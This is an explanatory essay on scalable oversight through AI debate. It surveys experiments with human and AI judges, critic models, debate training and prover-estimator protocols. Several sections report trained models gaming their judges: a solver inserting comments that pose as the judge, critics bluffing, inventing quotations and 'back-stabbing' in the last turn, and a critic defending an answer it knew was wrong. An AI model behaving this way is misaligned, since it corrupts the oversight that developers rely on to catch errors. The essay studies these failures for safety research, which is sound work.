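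Deference can also look like good oversight. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts for the factual questions. People were most accurate when they had not questioned the model, and each further exchange was associated with lower odds of a right answer. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model did harm. But the pattern suggests that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and defers to a model that gets 75% of the rest right will score 82.5%, without catching any of the model's mistakes on the questions they can't answer themselves. This advantage over the model alone disappears once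 the model knows everything the person does.

Deference is still a poor safeguard, because it works only if the AI is right and honest. If an AI answered 99 questions correctly and lied on the hundredth, a deferential overseer would accept the lie, and that answer might be the one that mattered. Deference is also useless for training, because an overseer who accepts every answer rewards false ones as much as true ones. A judge whose catch rate is higher than the false reversal rate is more likely to reward a true answer than a false one, even if the judge's own verdicts are less accurate than the system's answers.

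The right comparison depends on what the debate is for. A hospital that wants the most accurate answer to a surgical question should ask whether judges are right more often after a debate than when they defer to the AI. A developer training a model or looking for deception should ask how much more often the judge rejects false answers than true ones, and whether that difference remains when the judge knows what the model usually gets right.

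An experiment could answer both questions by telling judges the AI's answer and how often the AI is right, then showing them a full debate. If the AI were right 90% of the time and judges wrongly rejected 5% of its correct answers, they would have to catch more than 45% of its mistakes to be right more often than someone who always accepted its answers.

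## When does an AI critic help a weaker AI judge?

People can score only a small share of the answers a model gives during training. Their time is expensive, and by the time they have scored a batch, the model may no longer give similar answers. Developers therefore often use a second AI model to do the scoring, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). This can be very cheap; in one recent experiment, a debate and its verdict cost about six cents.

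If the scoring model is weaker than the model in training, it may reward answers that only look good. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) compares this to paying an expert according to how good the work looks to a non-expert. A critic might help by showing the scoring model where to look.

### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine sets of questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself judged. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also compared debate with a judge who answered alone.

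When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article worked better. Results were mixed on maths, science and logic questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Much of debate's earlier success may therefore have come from debaters passing on facts the judge couldn't see, rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

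Kenton and colleagues also studied cases in which the stronger model argued for the answer it believed, as it would in ordinary use. With no opponent, the judge was about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. With an opponent that had to attack every answer, right or wrong, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones. The opponent thus raised both the catch rate and the false reversal rate, as opposing experts did in Levett and Kovera's mock trials. Because the model was usually right, adding an opponent did not improve the judge's overall accuracy.

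### A critic that is free to agree

The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removed that obligation. Each debate had four steps.

1. A strong model, the proposer, answers a question.
2. A copy of the same model, the critic, reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees with it.
3. Both speak twice. They speak at the same time, so neither can see the other's current speech.
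4. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the answer is right.

The critic succeeds by being right about the answer rather than by defeating the proposer, so it gives the judge a second opinion. In consultancy, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic.

The judges assessed answers to 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. Hidden tests had graded the programming answers. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In every pairing, the debater was better than its judge at solving the problems. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 63% of the puzzles alone, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13%.

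The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because a judge can reach a high accuracy just by accepting everything. For each of the two verdicts, "right" and "wrong", they calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the verdict "wrong", a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer that the judge rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong". If 75 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75%. Its F1 score is 86% for "right" but zero for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is 43%.

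| Debaters and judge | Task | Catch rate: consultancy → debate | False reversal rate: consultancy → debate | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 39% → 67% | 5% → 5% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 51% → 78% | 1% → 0% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 30% → 53% | 4% → 1% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 58% → 58% | 7% → 5% | +1.4 |
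| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | 62% → 57% | 16% → 12% | −0.2 |

The catch rates and false reversal rates are calculated from the paper's error counts. They are approximate because the two formats did not always cover exactly the same answers. The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

In the three successful pairings, the critic helped the judge reject many more wrong answers without making it reject more right ones. The opposing experts in the mock trials failed to do this. The improvement is especially useful in training, where accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

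These judges also made fewer errors than they would have by accepting every answer. The first judge in the table was wrong 12% of the time after a debate, compared with 26% if it had accepted every answer. With a catch rate of 67% and a false reversal rate of 5%, its scrutiny would reduce errors as long as more than about 6% of answers were wrong. For the people who judged Carro and colleagues' debates, the threshold was 31%. But the problems were hard, with proposers getting 26% to 40% of them wrong, and a more accurate proposer's mistakes might be harder to catch.

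### Why the critic made no difference in two pairings

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference to two conditions. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. All the debaters were better at checking answers than at finding them, so that alone is not enough. As a critic, gpt-oss-120B rejected about 47% of the wrong programs, while its smaller judge rejected about 60% when it saw only the program, so the judge had little to learn from the critic. Qwen3.5-122B rejected about 73% as a critic, while its judge alone rejected only 36%.

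The critic helped Opus 4.5 in a different way, by leading it to reject fewer right answers. When the judge saw the proposed grid without any argument for it, it rejected about 35% of the right answers, perhaps because it could solve few of the puzzles itself. The critic's first statement cut this to about 1%, although the judge then accepted slightly more wrong answers.

If a critic helps because of its advantage over the judge, a better judge should need the critic less. In a test of this, Qwen3.5-122B replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge of the same debates. The benefit of debate over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3, because the new judge did much better than the old one without a critic and about the same with one.

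The judge's instructions also affected the result. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to find a failing input before rejecting a program. In some transcripts, the judge invented a bug instead. It rejected one correct program for corrupting the last item in a list, although the preceding line of code prevented that. A simpler prompt raised the Qwen judge's score in consultancy by 8 points but hardly changed it in debate, so debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points, which is probably the fairer estimate for that pairing.

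The other condition is that the judge must check the criticism for itself. To measure this, the researchers had a Claude Opus model read transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. The three successful judges did so in at least 88% of cases in both consultancy and debate. The rate fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. Once a critic had spoken, these two judges more often summarised what each side had said instead of checking it. No person checked the Opus model's labels, so the exact rates are uncertain, but small labelling errors could not explain the drop for gpt-oss-20B.

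Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either one alone would be enough. The three successful pairings also involved the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions on a sample of questions with known answers before relying on a critic.

### A counterexample the judge can check

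In one programming problem, the program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree with *n* points. One point is the root, and every other point is attached to a point above it. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points below it, plus one for the point itself. These sizes must add up to *s*, and the program should print "No" if that is impossible.

The proposer's program printed "No" if *s* was smaller than *n*, but that test is too weak. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every other point is directly connected to the root: the root contributes *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 points contributes 1. A judge can therefore test the program with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, since the smallest possible sum for three points is 5.

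1. The program compares 3 with 3, finds that *s* is not smaller than *n*, and carries on.
2. It hangs two points from the root.
3. It prints "Yes" with this tree, whose subtree sizes add up to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 instead of 3.

The judge does not have to know how to solve the problem to follow these steps. Without a critic, it had accepted the program after retracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. After the debate, it tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 and rejected the program.

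In the transcript that Elasky and colleagues publish, the critic formally agreed that the program was right, although they credit it with pointing out the flaw. In its visible working, the critic found that the minimum was 2*n* − 1, then decided to defend the position it had already taken. The judge ran the decisive test itself and marked both sides wrong. It may have picked up the idea from the critic's working.

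In a debate between gpt-oss models, the critic raised a valid objection, but the judge failed to check it. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, when the right answer was 1. The critic named that input in its last speech. The judge then wrongly wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that most oversight research scores only the verdict, not whether the judge found the real error. When Qwen3-4B was the judge, the model that reviewed its verdicts classed 30% to 75% of its correct rejections as lucky, depending on the format, because Qwen3-4B had not done the work to justify them.

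Mistakes in the answer key can make a good debate look bad. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a widely used programming test, judges who saw a debate appeared to accept 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the program. The researchers traced the problem to the test and found faults in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One task required a list of days including both the first and the last, but its answer key was one day short, so the full list, which both debaters gave and the judge rightly accepted, was marked wrong.

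### Do the replies matter?

Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first statement did as well as those who saw the whole debate. In the three successful pairings, the two sets of verdicts matched in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out the later speeches also cut the cost of a debate between Opus models from $1.55 to $0.76. Kenton and colleagues had also found that three rounds of argument were no better than one.

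To benefit, the judges needed a critic that argued the answer was wrong, not just more to read. When two independent consultants each defended its own answer, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did not clearly improve and the Qwen3-4B judge got worse.

This doesn't fit well with the original theory of debate, in which a long exchange narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. On these tasks, a single objection was often already small enough for the judge to check. The result may not hold for long pieces of work with no answer key, such as a research plan, or for models trained to debate.

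### Discussion among equal models

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a process with no judge, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasons, revise their own answers and then vote. No model is assigned to find mistakes, so the process resembles a discussion among conference reviewers more than a trial.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared these discussions with a plain vote on the models' first answers. They used five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions.

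| Model | One copy alone | Best form of discussion | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Much of the apparent benefit of discussion therefore comes from having several answers to count. Qwen's result depends heavily on one arithmetic test, in which the vote scored 99% and no form of discussion scored above 84%. Without that test, the vote and the best form of discussion are level for Qwen, and the vote is still about two points ahead for Llama.

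In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) had ten groups of three small models discuss three kinds of question. Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations, including all ten on common-sense questions, though many of the changes were small. It helped most often with school maths, where six groups improved. On a test with four options per question, three copies of Mistral-7B fell from 34% to 24% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Wynn and colleagues found that models often gave up right answers after reading the others' wrong reasoning, and tended to agree instead of challenging it.

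How often models switch depends on what the majority thinks. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) had groups of models solve logic puzzles about people who always lie, always tell the truth or do either. Models that agreed with a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Those that agreed with a wrong majority corrected themselves 34.4%, 30.0% or 3.6% of the time, depending on the model, with the better models doing so more often. In Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges, a model that was alone in being right switched to the majority's answer about a quarter of the time.

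Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Imagine that a model's belief is a tally, with 6 marks for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so that it gives the right answer 60% of the time. It hears from another model with the same belief and adds a mark for whatever that model answers. There is a 60% chance that the tally becomes 7 to 4, or 63.6% for the right answer, and a 40% chance that it becomes 6 to 5, or 54.5%. The average is

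0.6 × 63.6% + 0.4 × 54.5% = 60%

After a model counts other models' answers, it is on average no more likely to be right than before. A quantity whose expected value stays the same like this is called a *martingale*. The same holds for larger groups and more rounds, as long as the models start with the same beliefs and only count each other's answers. But the calculation doesn't allow for a model checking an argument and finding it sound, which is how debate is supposed to work.

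*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, in which discussion can beat a vote if at least one of the first answers strongly fits the truth. Both theories are compatible with the results from AI judges, where one participant has to have found the mistake and another has to be able to recognise it. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) similarly identifies the main difficulty as extracting the right answer when the models disagree.

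### Teams in which nobody is responsible

Models that work together on a project can overlook a danger that one of them working alone would have dealt with. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the single agent and the team each had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

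The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's catch rate was 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. But more capable models did not consistently make teams less safe. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

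Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers for each programmer, peer review among the programmers, and review by the manager. In each version, the programmer needed the reviewer's approval to finish a piece of work. None of these closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

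Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any part of it. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 26 percentage points higher with a lead than with the ordinary team, compared with 24 points higher with a single agent. The lead helped less with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. The most reliable arrangement combined a lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the share by 32 points.

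The likely cause is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. They explained much less of the difference in the news task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the only cause.

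In another version of the sepsis experiment, all eight programmer agents were told that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem they saw, but this did not close the gap.

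## What happens when AI debaters are trained to win?

Training a model can make its judge unreliable, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 maths problems right, and a judge accepts all 60 right answers and 4 of the 40 wrong ones, so it catches 90% of the wrong answers. Suppose those 4 all claimed that a famous theorem settled the problem. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and the kinds that score well become more common. The model will therefore learn to cite the theorem whenever it can't solve a problem. Eventually the judge accepts all 100 answers and catches none of the wrong ones.

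A critic, by contrast, is rewarded when the judge rejects an answer, so it learns whatever makes the judge reject answers, including right ones. This raises the false reversal rate, whereas judge hacking by a solver lowers the catch rate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* did not train its models on the judge's verdicts, so it could not show how far either kind of hacking would go. But Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method, hoping that each side would expose the other's tricks.

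One way to imitate training with little compute is to have a model write up to 20 answers and keep the one the judge rates highest. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten programming questions. Without a critic, the chosen answers convinced the judge more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also choosing the critic's best attempts brought only small gains, which could have been due to chance.

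### Training a solver against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard competition maths. The model played two roles, a solver called Alice and a critic called Bob.

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
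3. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and judges whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six of the eight favour Alice, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.

The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice for matching them.

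| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| The judge, after reading only Alice's solution | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| The judge, after also reading Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| The true answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers, although the gain was only two percentage points. The steadiness of accuracy after its peak matters more in practice, because a developer who needs an AI judge usually has no true answers to compare with and so can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

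To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. If *e* is the share of Alice's answers that are wrong, *r* is the share the judge rejects, and *s* and *f* are the catch rate and the false reversal rate, then:

MCC = (s − f) × √[e(1 − e) / (r(1 − r))]

The coefficient is zero when the judge rejects right answers as often as wrong ones. It declined steadily in the run without a critic but stayed stable for much longer in the run with one.

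Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Alice also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same period and became more superficial. With a critic, Alice did not start posing as the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

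The rewards also led Alice to stop following the researchers' instruction to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower than it did without the instruction, but training raised it to about the same peak, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they have not tried it on a model that has learned to deceive.

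### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe early runs without a word limit in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Bob's critiques grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers solved this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

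The limit did not make Bob honest. Early in training, Bob often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. In some critiques, it correctly identified steps that Alice had skipped. In others, it quibbled about the wording of the problem or announced a catastrophic flaw in capital letters.

Bob's bluffs worked better on a weaker judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level that training had reached with the ordinary judge, where replies had made no difference. Elasky and colleagues had also found that replies added nothing, but the critics in their study had not learned to bluff.

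Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't think Bob has to be honest. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, the developer discards Bob and keeps only Alice's first answer, so Bob's lies matter only if they make that answer worse.

This is a reasonable defence, but it leaves two problems. A critic limited to 100 words may not be able to explain a subtle mistake, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge. Alice and Bob are also the same model, so the system that answers users' questions has practised bluffing as well as solving problems. The experiment did not measure deception outside the debates, so it is unknown whether that habit carries over.

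Another of their experiments shows that a critic can recognise a mistake and still fail to convince the judge of it. When the researchers rewarded Bob for classifying Alice's solutions correctly, Bob became accurate. When they instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, Bob improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too erratic to learn from.

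### When the critic hacks the judge

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update*, ran a similar experiment with less encouraging results. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose and criticise solutions to competition maths problems, with a much smaller Llama model as judge. The proposals became more accurate during training. As in Google DeepMind's experiment, debate with the Llama judge did better than training without a critic but worse than training on the true answers.

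But the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 training steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that the proposal seemed correct, waited for the proposer's reply, and then attacked the proposal in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" strategy. A stronger judge, the original Qwen model, also began rejecting more correct proposals, but more slowly.

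Accuracy improved while the judge got worse, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. It makes many mistakes, but a right answer still scores 15 percentage points higher on average, so training still rewards the proposer for being right. If a judge accepts 98% of right answers and 97% of wrong ones, a right answer scores only one point higher. A critic can raise both the catch rate and the false reversal rate without closing the gap between them.

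However, a judge that rejects most right answers would be useless for checking an AI system's work after training. It could also slow training, because a small gap is hard to detect when the verdicts vary randomly.

The two teams explain the hacking differently. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the easier problems that Wells and colleagues used, and judge solutions to them well. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). Their own experiment used harder problems and more capable models. Their explanation is plausible, because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find and can win only by bluffing.

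Wells and colleagues blame the rules of the debate, which always reward the critic for persuading the judge that the proposal is wrong, never reward it for being honest, and let it speak last. They expect other models to behave similarly under the same rules. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

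Google DeepMind's main experiment had the same two features: Bob spoke last and gained nothing from honesty. Its critic dominated the debate until the researchers limited how much it could write. The word limit may therefore explain much of the difference. Critics in the Qwen experiment could write up to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words, while Bob could write at most 150. Nobody has yet tested this by running the Qwen experiment with short critiques. Wells and colleagues also report only one run of each version, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

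The teams may also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that an untrained critic gave results similar to or worse than no critic. Wells and colleagues mention forthcoming work suggesting that an untrained critic may do better than a trained one. If so, the benefit comes from having a critic rather than from the contest between two improving opponents that was much of the original reason for debate.

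### An error that nobody can find

So far, the critic's problem has been getting the judge to see a mistake, but sometimes the critic can't find the mistake either. Barnes and Christiano discovered this when they tested debate with human debaters on physics questions. In *Debate update* (2020), they call it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose Alice presents a hundred-step calculation to show that a proposed bridge will stand. The conclusion depends on every step, and one is false. Bob has studied many bridges and can tell that this one will fall, but neither he nor Alice knows which step is wrong. Bob can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

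If one of the argument's 100 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 90% chance of missing it. A judge who started out thinking the argument equally likely to be sound or unsound should therefore be only about 53% confident that it is sound after finding no error in those ten steps. To have a 95% chance of finding the false step, the judge would have to check 95 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

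Suppose instead that the bridge is safe and all hundred steps are true, but a dishonest Bob insists that one of them must be wrong. The judge hears the same kind of argument and the same vague objection, and the ten checked steps are again fine. If the judge always sides with Alice, she can win with a false argument as long as it has enough steps, but if the judge always sides with Bob, nobody can prove anything with a long argument.

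The prime-counting debate described earlier avoided this problem because Bob could count the primes in each half of the range and say which half was wrong. If Bob could do that with the bridge calculation, seven halvings would be enough to find the false step. The original theory assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always tell which half was wrong.

Dishonest debaters don't need to know where their own mistakes are. In a simple strategy described by Barnes and Christiano, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and implies the answer. After repeating this enough times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false but plausible claims to support almost anything.

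Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and found no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. If a judge is 99% sure of each of a hundred steps, and any mistakes are independent, the chance that all the steps are true is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.95% sure of every step.

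They concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if someone searching it could find any flaw in it, or if the argument would still hold despite a few flaws. This excludes much of what experts know. An engineer with long experience may be right to be 90% confident in a bridge, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

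*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches a question simple enough for a person to answer. If neither side can identify a mistake, Bob wins.

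In the bridge example, Bob can give each of the hundred steps a probability of 99%. Together they give the conclusion only a 37% chance of being true, so Alice has to challenge one of them as too low. As a simplified scoring rule, suppose Alice gains 0.01 if the chosen step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. Alice doesn't know which step is false, so the expected gain is:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

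Alice, the prover, can't exploit an error she can't find. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, the estimator, can choose probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, without using much more computing power than she does. If Bob is honest, he can therefore win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if she has hidden the mistake.

The guarantee for honest provers is weaker, because it covers only arguments that are *stable*, meaning that small changes in Bob's probabilities don't change the conclusion. A chain of a hundred essential steps is not stable, because Bob can defeat it by giving every step 99%. By contrast, if a hundred independent tests support the bridge's safety and any 60 would be enough, the conclusion is still almost certain when each test has a 99% chance of being right.

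If the guarantees hold in practice, the method will reject some true answers supported only by fragile arguments, but it should rarely accept false ones. For safety, rejecting a true answer is the better kind of mistake. However, if Alice relies on many pieces of evidence to make an argument stable, they have to be independent, and nothing in the debate checks that they are. A hundred tests that use the same faulty sensor can all wrongly pass, much as several fingerprint examiners all wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield.

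The proofs also assume that training produces debaters who play the game well. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train small Llama models to play it, using questions about long reading passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach. But their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and in a sample debate, the prover split a claim into parts that had little to do with it. The experiment is weak evidence about what more capable models could learn.

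The most important assumption Brown-Cohen and colleagues make is that human judgment is an *oracle*, a source whose answers to the final questions are correct by definition. They prove that a debate can reduce a hard question to an easy one, but their proof doesn't cover cases where the person gets the easy one wrong.

### Judges with predictable mistakes

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that a judge's random mistakes add noise to training, but a debater can exploit systematic ones. If a judge gets 99% of simple questions right but always fails on the other 1%, and those failures are scattered at random, a dishonest debater who can steer the debate towards any of 100 simple questions has a 63% chance of having at least one the judge will get wrong, which is all the debater needs. As Carro and colleagues explain, Voudouris and colleagues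 therefore think it crucial to measure how a judge does on the worst questions a debater can reach, as well as on average.

Human judges have weaknesses of this kind. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Their accuracy also varied greatly by story, at 72% for "Our Quarterback Is Missing" and 29% for "The Missing Briefcase".

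Voudouris and colleagues propose juries as a remedy. If three judges each fail on 1% of questions, and their failures are independent, a majority will fail on only about 0.03%. A debater who can choose among 100 questions would then have about a 3% chance of finding one on which the majority fails, compared with 63% against a single judge. If all three judges fail on the same questions, the chance stays at 63%, which is why the proposal is for diverse juries.

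Diversity may be hard to achieve. When *SLMJury* (2026) tested small AI models as judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges made most of the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from expanding panels of AI judges from three to seven. Majority voting did help the people in their experiment, but it would lower accuracy on a subject like the briefcase story. If three independent judges were each right 29% of the time, the majority would be right 20% of the time.

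Another approach is to design the debate assuming the judge will make mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests letting Bob rewrite the judge's answers to a small share of questions. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. This works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is less clear how it would work with realistic ones. It would also make a true answer harder to defend if the only argument for it is fragile.

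*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human error in a simpler setting, where a person checks a single AI's claim piece by piece and rejects it as soon as a check fails. More checks catch more false claims but also cause more true claims to be rejected by mistake. A reviewer who gets each check right 98% of the time may accept a true claim only about 67% of the time after 20 checks. Both methods require a limit on how often the judge errs, and an error rate measured on ordinary questions will underestimate the judge's errors if debaters can choose which questions the judge answers.

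## How often do red teams change a decision?

An AI debate ends with a verdict, but a developer who receives a red team's report may do nothing. Two rates therefore matter: how often a red team finds a serious fault when one exists, and how often the developer changes its plans after hearing about one. It might cancel the release, delay it, retrain the model or limit who can use it.

Let *p* be the share of serious faults that the red team finds, and *a* the share of those findings that lead the developer to change its plans. The catch rate of the whole process is then

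s = p × a

If a red team finds 60% of serious faults (*p*) and the developer acts on half of its findings (*a*), the developer acts on 30% of serious faults. A red team that found 80% would raise this to 40%, but the developer could raise it to 60% by acting on everything the original team found. Researchers have begun to measure *p* in experiments, but the public record on *a* contains only individual cases.

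### Do appointed critics improve decisions?

Groups appointed people to argue against their plans long before anyone red-teamed an AI model. A *devil's advocate* attacks a proposal. In *dialectical inquiry*, the critic also puts forward a rival proposal. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarises past research as showing that groups perform better with either technique than with uncontested expert advice. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not.

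The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an appointed critic works as well as a sincere one. People heard the same arguments either from someone who believed them or from someone assigned to play devil's advocate. Those who heard the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who heard the devil's advocate, even when the second group knew that the advocate privately agreed with the arguments. The role itself therefore seems to weaken the effect. In an earlier experiment, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for the opinion they already had, so appointing a critic can leave a group more attached to its first judgment.

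In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth suggests that organisations like devil's advocates because they want the benefits of dissent "without the conflict or dislike". De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed beforehand. This may be partly because members who start with different answers are more likely to have the right one among them.

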